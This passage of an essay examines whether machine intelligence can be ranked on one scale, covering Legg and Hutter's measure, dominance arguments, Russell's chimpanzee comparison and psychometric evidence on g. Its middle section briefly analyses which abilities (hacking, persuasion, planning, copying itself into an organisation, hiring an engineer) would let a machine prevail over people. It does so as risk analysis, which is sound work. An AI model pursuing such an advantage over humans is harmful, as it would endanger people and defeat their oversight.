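With the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.50, and B scores 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.40. With the second, A drops to 0.325 and B rises to 0.50. B now ranks as the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed and each environment's complexity has changed by only one bit.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by one of the measure's inventors, shows how much a score can depend on the reference machine. It describes an environment in which an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever again. The paper shows that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, every agent that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999, and every agent that makes the wrong one scores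 below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. Even AIXI would score almost nothing if it made the wrong choice.

They also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, will score almost as high as possible on a suitable machine. The proof uses an environment that gives an agent no further reward once it departs from the favoured behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

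Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they found that the order of their simple examples wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, so a defender could rule them out.

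But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily the possible machines simulate one another, but his method has no solution. We could instead require a short translation program between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement also might not exclude the rigged machines, because a machine can give one environment 99.9% of the weight by adding ten bits to every other program, which shrinks all the other weights about a thousandfold.

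Leike and Hutter prove that relying on dominance instead of weights also fails if the list includes every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment leads both to the point where their choices differ, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Each agent does better in some environments of this kind, so neither dominates the other, even if one is AIXI and the other does nothing.

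The measure also fits badly with predictions of machines many times more intelligent than people. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose a reference machine on which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. No agent can score above 1, so on that machine even AIXI scores less than twice as high as the random agent. Anyone who predicts a machine a thousand times more intelligent than people must be using a different scale.

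*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, too few on any ordinary machine to state the rules of chess, let alone describe a company or a war. We would therefore learn very little from the score about how well an agent copes with either.

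### Whether the facts favour one number

Spearman proposed a single number, as did Legg and Hutter, but they made different claims about it. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes generality, the claim that a system performs well across many tasks, from realism, the claim that some real inner property makes it do so. Legg and Hutter's score, like a decathlon total, measures success without explaining it, whereas Spearman's *g* is supposed to explain it.

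Dhar and colleagues think we should evaluate AI by generality alone. They first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, but then somebody has to decide how often each task comes up, which is the problem of weights again. They also point out that an average hides differences, since a system that fails only at trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only at the hardest.

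To deal with this, they propose measuring how tightly a system's successes cluster when we arrange the tasks by difficulty. Tighter clustering counts as greater generality. But this measure can't rank systems by ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has more widely spread successes than one that stops at 5, so its generality score is only about 35% of the weaker system's.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as the prototype of a family in which each choice of non-negative weights gives a different way of scoring agents. We can therefore put a person, a parrot and a program on one scale in infinitely many ways. The sceptics' strongest objection is that nothing about the agents or the world makes one of these scales the right one.

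A defender of general ability needs a way to decide how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, but this doesn't determine the weights until someone chooses a reference machine. We could weight environments by how often they occur, but bats and people encounter very different ones. Spearman's approach is more promising because it relies on a pattern in the agents' own results, which is that those who do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. Where this pattern holds, the choice of weights matters much less, and researchers can estimate the common factor from the scores. They have to look for the pattern separately in people, animals and machines.

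## The case that "superhuman" needs no single scale

Some of Kelly's critics think we can call a machine smarter than people without finding a common factor behind its abilities or agreeing on how to weight them. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that "smarter than humans" has a meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions. He claimed no informed opinion on whether human intelligence is one thing or several, and he thought the question was open for machines.

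Felten's example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting accurately and with power. He says every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than he is, because they are all far better than him at every one of these skills. This is dominance, and it lets us rank him below the professionals without deciding how much running counts compared with throwing. A machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same way.

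Philosophers call the principle behind this Strong Pareto. As Hedden and Muñoz state it for value in general in *Dimensions of Value*, something that is better on one dimension and at least as good on every other is better overall. Not everyone accepts the principle, and they defend it against recent counterexamples, but it is far easier to accept than any particular set of weights.

Kelly's own essay leaves room for this reply. He treats each type of cognition as a continuum, so he can hardly deny that a machine might be further along than we are on all of them. He predicts that this won't happen, and expects progress in AI to produce "extra-human" results instead, outside our experience but not necessarily above it. But that prediction makes sense only if it is meaningful to talk about a machine surpassing us at everything.

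### How often one agent beats another at everything

Dominance is useful only if it happens often enough. Suppose we pick two people at random and compare them on ten abilities, where scores on each ability are normally distributed and uncorrelated with scores on the others. The first person has a 1/2 chance of winning on each ability, and so a 1/1,024 chance (1/2 multiplied by itself ten times) of winning on all ten. The second person has the same chance, so one of them dominates the other in only 1 pair in 512.

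Longer lists of criteria make dominance rarer still. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, show that when two options are compared on *m* independent criteria, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1). They study problems such as designing a drug, where potency must be weighed against side effects and cost. In artificial problems with about a thousand possible designs each, fewer than 5% of designs were not dominated by any other when there were two criteria, compared with about half when there were seven and more than 99% when there were twenty.

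People's abilities may be correlated, which makes dominance more common. Suppose that any two of the ten abilities have a correlation of 0.5. The differences between the two people's scores then also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. We can build ten differences with exactly this property from eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_{10}$:

$$D_i = Z_i - Z_0 \qquad (i = 1, \dots, 10)$$

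Here $D_i$ is the first person's lead on ability $i$, in suitable units. All ten leads share the term $Z_0$, which accounts for half the variance of each, so any two leads have a correlation of 0.5.

The first person wins on every ability only if all ten leads are positive, which happens when $Z_0$ is the smallest of the eleven draws. All eleven come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the chance is 1/11. The second person has the same chance. One of the two therefore dominates in 2/11 of pairs, or about 18%, and we can't rank the other 82% in this way.

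*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) quotes a general formula that gives the same answer and also covers other correlations. At a correlation of 0.8, one person dominates the other in about 46% of pairs, so most pairs of peers have at least one reversal among ten abilities even when the abilities are quite strongly correlated. The sceptics are right that we usually can't rank two people without choosing weights.

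The result changes when the agents are far apart. Suppose a kind of machine scores, on average, 3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) higher than people on each of ten uncorrelated abilities, and its scores vary as much as people's do. Only about one person in 740 scores that far above the human average on a given ability. Because both scores vary, the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times that of either score, so the machine's average lead is 3/√2, or about 2.12, standard deviations of the difference. The machine therefore has a 98.3% chance of beating a random person on any one ability, and a chance of 0.983¹⁰, or about 84%, of winning on all ten.

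The table gives the same calculation for other leads.

| Average lead on each ability, in standard deviations | Chance of winning on one ability | Chance of winning on all ten | Chance of winning on at least nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 6% | 27% |
| 2 | 92% | 44% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Peers are usually incomparable, but agents far apart in ability usually aren't. The last column also shows why Bostrom was wise to write "virtually all" domains instead of "all". An agent with a lead of 3 standard deviations on each of fifty abilities has only about a 43% chance of winning on every one, because more abilities mean more opportunities for an upset. If we allow a few exceptions, the stronger agent nearly always counts as better overall, and a peer still hardly ever does.

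None of this requires an interval scale, because stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order wouldn't change who wins.

The calculation assumes, though, that the machine leads on everything, which the sceptics doubt. If it leads by 3 standard deviations on nine abilities and trails by 3 on the tenth, its chance of dominating a random person is only about 1.5%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to keep weaknesses of this kind, and arithmetic can't rule that out.

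### Russell's chimpanzees

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also thinks the warnings about AI don't depend on dominance. He answered Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that also appears in his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He starts with Felten's point that a machine could exceed us "in all relevant dimensions of intelligence", which would make it smarter than us even by Kelly's strict standards. He adds that this "rather strong assumption" is unnecessary.

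Russell writes that chimpanzees probably beat us at short-term memory, even for strings of digits, and that this ability is an important part of intelligence. If Kelly were right, it would be meaningless to say that we are smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it, and to the species we have already wiped out. Researchers dispute the memory experiments behind his example, but he could have made the same argument with Kelly's example of squirrels and their acorns.

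One of the passage's two arguments is that Kelly's reasoning must be wrong because it would stop us from saying that we are smarter than chimpanzees, which we plainly are. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) reads the passage this way and praises Russell for showing that the sceptics' argument proves too much. Kelly could accept this consequence and reply that people think they are smarter only because they value what people are good at.

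That reply does not refute the other argument. Even if "smarter than a chimpanzee" means nothing, chimpanzees are still at our mercy, largely because of our abilities. If the sceptic is right about the word, the danger remains, and we only have to describe it in other words.

Russell doesn't defend a single scale. He agrees that we can't rank all humans in strict order of intelligence, since one person may have more spatial and less social intelligence than another. He also calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. He disagrees with Kelly only about whether this makes the warnings about AI empty.

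### Clear cases and close ones

The comparison between people and chimpanzees seems clear even though neither side dominates. Such comparisons are common in ordinary language. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss the word "healthy", which covers hearts, muscles, bones and freedom from disease. Suppose Bill has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and there is a long row of possible versions of Suzy, all with slightly worse muscles and bones than Bill. Each Suzy has a slightly better heart than the one before, so that the first has a worse heart than Bill and the last has a far better one.

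Bill dominates the first Suzy, so she is less healthy than he is. The last Suzy seems at least as healthy as he is, although her muscles and bones are worse. For some versions in between, it is unclear who is healthier, because there are several acceptable ways to combine the parts of health and they give different answers. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards calling these cases vague, while some other philosophers hold that neither person is healthier and that they aren't equally healthy either. On both views, "healthier" is still a meaningful word despite these cases.

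*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fool's joke published a few weeks before Kelly's essay, makes a similar point. It offers mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that nobody can say what "human-level largeness" means, since it could be height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Any future machine will surely be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others, the argument goes, so nobody needs to fear a giant machine.

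The joke works because a freight train is bigger than a person on any measure anyone would use. A lamp post, which Garfinkel and colleagues mention as a machine that exceeds us in a "narrow" dimension, is a harder case. A sceptic can fairly answer that today's AI systems are more like lamp posts than trains, and that nobody has shown that the many plausible measures of intelligence would agree about any machine. But this objection is about which machines exist or will exist, so better evidence could overturn it.

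### Who chooses the list?

A commenter on Felten's post raised a harder objection. We know pretty well what skills a centre fielder needs, and we can measure them objectively. The commenter doubted that we can define and measure intelligence as well, and suspected that people who proclaim AI superior have to change the rules of the game to do it.

The objection applies to every claim of dominance, and also to Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest". A machine may qualify much sooner if those domains are the subjects of university exams than if they include telling jokes, caring for a frightened child and finding a lost key in a cluttered house. The same machine could meet the standard on one list and fail it on the other, and we can't learn which list to use by studying the machine.

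Listing everything would avoid the choice, but as Leike and Hutter's proof shows, no agent would then dominate any other.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest". They mean this as a criticism of overall rankings, but it also suggests a reply. Asking whether a machine could threaten people already specifies which goals and environments are of interest. The relevant abilities are those that determine who prevails when a machine's goals conflict with ours. Sonar and acorn-finding don't count, and neither does any human skill that wouldn't help us in such a conflict, however much we admire it.

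This also answers the complaint about human-centred standards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reasonably ask why apes shouldn't be the standard for intelligence. A list of abilities that matter in conflicts with people is human-centred because the danger is to humans. Assessing the danger humans pose to apes would require a separate list.

### Does the list of conflict abilities solve the problem?

The reply would be circular if the "abilities that decide conflicts" were whichever abilities the winner turned out to have. Russell's example doesn't show how to avoid this, because we already know the outcome between people and chimpanzees and can pick out the relevant abilities afterwards. We need to list the abilities in advance, from what we know about how people gain and lose power. Hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons research are obvious candidates, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names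 skills of this kind in his definition of advanced AI capability.

Even a list written in advance may not give us dominance. An adult chimpanzee is stronger than a person and would probably win an unarmed fight, so we don't dominate chimpanzees even on a list of abilities useful in conflict. We prevail because weapons and cooperation count for much more than strength. So a machine needs to be good enough at the abilities that matter most, and identifying those requires the weights that dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

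But these weights differ from the ones Chilson and Schwitzgebel attack. When we add up marks for arithmetic and jokes to get a total for intelligence, no fact could show that our weights are wrong. How much hacking contributes to winning a conflict, however, is a factual question, so its weight isn't arbitrary, even though it will vary with the situation and our uncertainty about it may be very large. Experts who disagree about it can argue from history, war games and security tests.

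The calculation with ten abilities also shows that the choice of opponent matters. A machine that scores 3 standard deviations above the average person would beat nearly everyone on most abilities. Yet in a city of a million people, about 1,350 would match or exceed that score on any one ability. Hardly any of them would match it on all ten, but people fight major conflicts through armies, companies and governments, which put specialists in charge of what they do best. To be superhuman in the sense that matters for a threat, a machine would have to outdo organised groups of our best specialists, who would also have machines of their own.

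Russell compares species, and no single human could have endangered the chimpanzees. We did it through large numbers, shared knowledge and tools accumulated over many generations. Developers can copy a program many times, so copies of a machine that is no better than a good specialist at each task might still work together as a very large organisation. A list of abilities measured one agent at a time would leave this out.

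Conflicts also depend on things other than abilities. A brilliant machine with no access to anything outside its own computer can do very little, and a virus with no intelligence can kill millions of people. We wiped out many species by clearing their habitat, not by outwitting them. Being superhuman at the listed abilities is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe, and Kelly's point that intelligence is only one factor in progress applies to conflict as well.

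A machine's weaknesses matter in a similar way. It might surpass everyone at hacking, persuasion and planning but be unable to repair a power station. If it depended on people for electricity, this gap might protect us better than all our other strengths together. The protection would last only until someone supplied the missing skill, which a machine very good at persuasion could arrange by hiring an engineer.

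## What human mental tests show

When abilities are strongly correlated, one agent is more often better than another at everything, and when neither is, their ranking depends less on how the abilities are weighted. Psychologists have measured such correlations in people since 1904, when Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones. Later studies found the same pattern in hundreds of sets of tests. Psychologists call it the **positive manifold**, meaning that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively.

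### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means people's scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other. The table below covers four tests from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. In arithmetic, people solve spoken problems in their heads, and in digit span they repeat strings of digits. In picture completion they spot what is missing from a drawing, and in object assembly they put cut-up figures back together. The numbers come from a table of eleven tests in *g factor (psychometrics)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

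| | Arithmetic | Digit span | Picture completion | Object assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Digit span | 0.47 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Picture completion | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Object assembly | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1 |

All six correlations are positive, and they average 0.31. Spearman proposed that every test depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. A test's **loading** is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is all that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.4. We can observe the correlations but not *g*, so the analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the table.

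Sometimes no loadings on *g* can reproduce the correlations between tests. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we can multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If the tests have loadings *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *g* is all they share, all three products equal *abcd*. Spearman used such equalities to check his theory. In the table, pairing arithmetic with digit span and picture completion with object assembly gives 0.47 × 0.41, or 0.19. The other two splits give 0.04 and 0.08.

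These are too far apart for a single factor to explain the whole table. The two number tests share something extra, and so do the two picture tests. Psychologists therefore add **group factors**, such as verbal ability or memory, that connect only some of the tests. The group factors also correlate positively with each other, so analysts can repeat the procedure on them and obtain a general factor above them. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in 1993 and ended up with three levels, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top.

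### How much one number captures

To measure how much of the variation between people a single number could capture, researchers usually use the **first principal component**, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). If each of the four tests above is rescaled to have a variance of 1, their total variance is 4. The first component has a variance of 1.95, so it captures 49% of the total.

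That sounds impressive, but four tests with no correlation at all would give 25%. The size of the battery (the set of tests a person takes) has a large effect, which we can work out exactly when every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*. All *n* tests then get the same weight. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, so each weight is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The variance of the weighted sum is $1/n$ times the sum of every entry in the correlation table, which has *n* ones on the diagonal and $n(n-1)$ entries equal to *r*. This gives $1 + (n-1)r$, and dividing by the total variance of *n* gives the component's share:

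$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

| Correlation between any two tests | 4 tests | 10 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 47.5% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 55% | 51% |

If the tests all correlate with each other at 0.3, the general component's share of the variance falls from 47.5% with four tests to 37% with ten, so shares from batteries of different sizes are not directly comparable. In the Wechsler data, the general component captures 48% of the variance across all eleven tests, based on the loadings listed on Kris Yotam's wiki. That is almost exactly its share for our four tests, but a 48% share from eleven tests implies an average correlation of over 0.4, compared with 0.31 among the four.

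The distortion arises because a principal component includes some of the variance that belongs to one test alone, which factor analysis tries to leave out. When all correlations equal *r*, a one-factor model gives a share of *r* of the total variance, whatever the number of tests. To compare two published percentages, readers therefore need to know the method and the number of tests behind each.

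### Whether different batteries find the same g

When scores on a set of mental tests all correlate positively, factor analysis will always produce a general factor, so finding one proves little. The psychologist John Horn objected that the general factor was a hodgepodge whose content depended on which tests the researcher included. Carroll accepted that the choice of tests influences it. If Horn was right, a score on the general factor is arbitrary, as sceptics say any total must be.

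Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested whether different test batteries measure the same *g*. Their sample was 436 adults aged 18 to 79 from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which included many of the twins' spouses and relatives. Over a week, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries, designed by different psychologists with different ideas of intelligence. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised visual patterns. The third, the Wechsler scale, was more balanced and mostly asked for free answers instead of multiple choice. The researchers extracted a separate *g* from each battery, and the three correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

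These correlations are between estimated factors, after the model has removed measurement error and whatever is specific to each test. Correlations between people's actual total scores would be lower. All three batteries also came from the same tradition of short indoor tests. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that *g* is an accident of which tests were chosen. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports in its abstract that it replicated the result with five batteries, and Johnson and Bouchard (2005) cited the original study as evidence against Horn's belief that different batteries would yield different general factors.

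A single test's loading is less stable. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1987 study by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who placed 17 tests in each of six batteries in turn. The loadings from one battery correlated with those from another at between 0.52 and 0.94, so how strongly a test seems to depend on *g* varies somewhat with the other tests in the battery.

Johnson and colleagues' data also show how much *g* leaves out. The tests' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.85, for a test about relationships in a family tree, down to 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance associated with *g*, and the squares average 38% over the 42 tests. Johnson and colleagues suggest that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They warn against treating the rest as noise, because tests measure it about as reliably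 as *g* and it also correlates from one battery to the next.

We can use these loadings to estimate how much the choice of weights matters for people. By the product rule, *g* alone gives pairs of the 42 tests an average correlation of about 0.37. Suppose ten abilities all correlate at that level, and one examiner gives triple weight to the first five while another gives triple weight to the other five. Their totals still correlate at 0.93, and they rank only about 12% of pairs of people differently. If the ten abilities were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate at 0.6 and the examiners would rank about 30% of pairs differently.

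Any sensible total puts most pairs of people in the same order, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry about arbitrary weights matters much less here than it does across species or machines. It still matters somewhat, because different totals disagree about one pair in eight, which is a lot if the ranking decides who gets a job. Ranking one person above another only when they score higher on all ten abilities would settle few of the doubtful cases, since with correlations of 0.37 between abilities this happens in only about 10% of pairs.

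### Outside the West

Most of the early evidence came from Western countries with compulsory schooling, so Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham searched for mental test data from non-Western, non-industrialised nations. They found 97 samples from 31 countries, with 52,340 people. According to *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, 71 of the samples yielded one factor unambiguously. The other 26 yielded several factors, and 23 of these samples had a single general factor above the others.

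The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, which Warne and Burningham describe as similar to Western samples. That comparison is rough because the test batteries differed. The number of samples with a general factor is better evidence, because the size of a battery can't create positive correlations.

The same mental test can measure different things in different societies. *The Factor Analysis of African Abilities and Attainments* drew on field studies of more than 5,000 people. Their scores on tests adapted from Western ones grouped together in patterns that fitted *g* and the usual verbal and numerical abilities. But some of the variation was unique to the society where they were tested, and the perceptual and spatial factors were less stable.

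### Gardner's separate intelligences

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner's separate intelligences when they question whether there is a general ability, and they credit him with observing "poor correlations among different types of intellectual skills in humans". Gardner first proposed these intelligences in 1983, and his list later grew to eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, naturalistic (recognising and classifying living things), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself).

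For *Beyond g*, a thesis that became a 2006 journal article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. Scores in different domains tended to rise together (a positive manifold) and showed a large general factor, which would not be expected if the intelligences were independent. Every purely cognitive test correlated with general ability. A mathematical reasoning test and, more surprisingly, a classification task from the naturalistic domain had the highest loadings on the general factor.

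All the tests correlated with general ability except the musical ones, the bodily ones and one of the two intrapersonal ones. Visser included nonverbal measures for most of the domains, which rules out one possible defence of Gardner, that the correlations arise entirely because written tests favour people with verbal skills.

The abilities that most people would call intellectual are therefore not independent. Whether the correlations between them are "poor" depends on the purpose. At a correlation of 0.37, one test accounts for about 14% of the variance in another, so a person's vocabulary is a weak guide to how well they can mentally rotate shapes. An average over many tests is a far better guide to general standing, because the peculiarities of individual tests tend to cancel out.

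Gardner also describes his opponents inaccurately. According to Education Next's *Reframing the Mind*, he holds that most psychometricians, the people who design and interpret mental tests, think intelligence is a single ability, but the great majority accept a hierarchy like Carroll's, with many abilities below the general one. They can agree with him that there are many abilities, but they disagree with him about whether those abilities are independent.

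The exceptions matter more if intelligence is the capacity to reach goals, because a goal may well require musical or physical skill, and Visser's results give no reason to expect those skills to rise with the other abilities. The evidence for *g* comes mostly from tasks that a psychologist can give in a room within a few minutes.

### Why the correlations don't prove a single cause

At least three mechanisms would produce the correlations behind *g* without any general ability, so *g* need not be a thing in the head, such as the mental energy Spearman proposed. *Illusory Essences* discusses a general bias in psychology, in which researchers treat a statistical factor as an inner essence and overlook causes that depend on circumstances.

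Godfrey Thomson described one of them in the early twentieth century. Suppose the mind contains a very large number *N* of small independent processes, which Thomson called bonds, and each test uses a random selection of them. A person's score is the sum of their strengths on the processes that the test uses. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the processes and another uses a fraction *q*, they will on average share *pqN*. The overlap is the only source of correlation, and the variances of the scores are proportional to *pN* and *qN*, so the correlation is

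$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \cdot qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

With 1,000 processes, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 250 will share about 160. The correlation is 160 divided by the square root of 640 × 250, which is 0.4. A factor analysis would produce a general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the square roots of 0.64 and 0.25. These loadings only show how many processes each test uses. No process in this imaginary mind is general, and the processes don't correlate with one another.

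Neither Spearman's equalities nor the agreement between batteries can detect the difference. The equalities hold in both cases because $\sqrt{pq}$ is also a product of two numbers, one for each test. If every battery samples widely from the same pool of processes, their general factors will match, as Johnson and colleagues found. Their result rules out a *g* that depends on the choice of tests, but Thomson's *g* doesn't depend on that choice either.

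Mutualism, the most fully worked-out rival, borrows its mathematics from ecology. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues imagine a study of lakes in which every measure of a lake's health correlates with every other. These correlations need not come from a hidden health factor, since clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. They suggest that mental abilities support one another in the same way during childhood. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently.

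In their model each ability $x_i$ grows according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The first part is ordinary growth that levels off. Here $a_i$ is the speed of growth and $K_i$ is the capacity, the level that the ability would reach on its own. The second part adds the help from other abilities, with $M_{ij}$ as the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. Growth stops when the two parts cancel, which happens when

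$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

So each ability ends up at its own capacity plus a contribution from each of the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every person's capacities independently, so a high capacity for one ability did not make a high capacity for another more likely. When they set every $M_{ij}$ to zero, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When they set every $M_{ij}$ to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well.

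The algebra shows why. With those settings, each finished ability is its own capacity plus a fifth of the sum of all sixteen capacities, all divided by 1.05. This sum varies a little from person to person by chance, and it affects all of a person's abilities. It therefore behaves like a general factor, even though the capacities in it are unrelated. One person's sum may be high because of memory capacities and another's because of language capacities, so two people with the same *g* needn't have anything in particular in common.

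The pattern held when the model was changed in many ways, including versions in which nearly a fifth of the links were harmful. When links were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced four group factors with a general one above, as in Carroll's hierarchy. The model also explains why tests in the first three years of life barely predict scores at eighteen, because abilities in the model start out uncorrelated and only gradually come to depend on one another.

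This shows that mutualism could produce *g*, but not that it does, because van der Maas and colleagues chose the strengths of the links rather than fitting the model to real test scores. They acknowledge that for some settings the mutualism model and an ordinary factor model imply the same correlations, so correlations from a single testing session can't always tell the two models apart.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third mechanism, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they hold that each test uses several processes and that tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. But they argue that the overlap is systematic. Some processes serve only one kind of task, such as rotating shapes, while the processes that control attention and hold information in mind serve nearly all of them. These shared processes also act as a bottleneck, so an excellent vocabulary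 can't make up for losing track of the question halfway through. On this theory, the general factor mostly reflects these control processes, and no single general ability is needed to explain it.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* frames the underlying question as whether *g* causes people's performance on tests or results from it. On the second view, *g* resembles a share index, which rises when most shares rise but doesn't push any of them up.

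### How defenders of g reply

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's theory that van der Maas and colleagues consider difficult to answer. First, if loadings depend on how many processes a test uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some very narrow tests have high ones. Second, some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while some that look similar, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, but if abilities drew on widely shared processes, losing some of those processes at random should weaken every ability a little.

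These objections count against purely random sampling. Process overlap theory mostly avoids them, because it allows a narrow test to rely heavily on a few widely shared processes and allows specific damage to impair a process that only one kind of task needs. Specific damage is also awkward for the view that *g* is one quantity behind all performance.

Defenders also point out that *g* predicts performance at school and at work. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes it as among the best predictors of both. The same review reports that the Wechsler tests with higher loadings on *g* generally predict school results better. This is good evidence that the tests measure more than skill at taking tests, but weaker evidence about causes. If lessons and jobs use many of the same processes as the tests, a measure of that overlap will predict performance in them whether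 or not a single ability underlies it.

The most direct argument for a general mental ability comes from genetics. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genes influence two traits. *Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports that genetic correlations between verbal, spatial, memory and other cognitive abilities are consistently above 0.5 and often close to 1. General ability also correlates with physical features of the brain, including its size and the condition of its white matter, according to a British Psychological Society report.

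But each rival explanation predicts something similar. If abilities help one another to grow, a gene that improves memory will indirectly improve reasoning and will show up as a gene for both. If many tests use the same control processes, genes for those processes will affect all of them. No single biological quantity is generally accepted as the cause of *g*, although van der Maas and colleagues agree that factors such as brain size and processing speed play a large part in intelligence. Several mechanisms may well operate at once, since a larger brain could improve many abilities together while those abilities also help one another.

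We can rank people without knowing why their abilities rise together, because total scores on different tests agree whatever the cause, but the cause matters for machines. If *g* is one property, such as fast and accurate processing, a machine with more of it should do better on tasks of all kinds. If *g* arises because skills support one another as a child develops, we don't have that reason to expect broad improvement in a machine.

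### What g and IQ leave unmeasured

*g* describes differences between people, not the contents of any one mind. If every driver in a race has an identical car, the results reflect differences between the drivers, even though no one could finish without an engine. In the same way, an ability that everybody has to the same degree adds nothing to the variance of test scores, so it can't affect *g*. Nearly all adults understand speech and can walk through a cluttered room, so these abilities have little effect on the statistics.

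The weights from human data therefore show only how much each test reveals about who is ahead among people. A person and a machine can also differ in abilities that all people share, and factor analysis of human scores can't show how much those abilities should count.

The correlations may also weaken among the most able. Spearman suspected this from data on schoolchildren and compared it with a steam engine, which doesn't go twice as fast when you shovel in twice the coal. In *The g Factor*, a summary of Jensen's 1998 book of that name, the blogger menghu reports that *g* explains relatively less of the variance in the upper half of the ability range than in the lower half. The bottleneck in process overlap theory would explain this, since people whose attention and memory are good enough for a task differ mainly in their specific skills. But the evidence is mixed. *Scant evidence for Spearman's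 law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* reports little sign of the effect at that age. If the effect is real in adults, one number summarises the abilities of outstanding people less well than those of average people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the scale upwards from Einstein.

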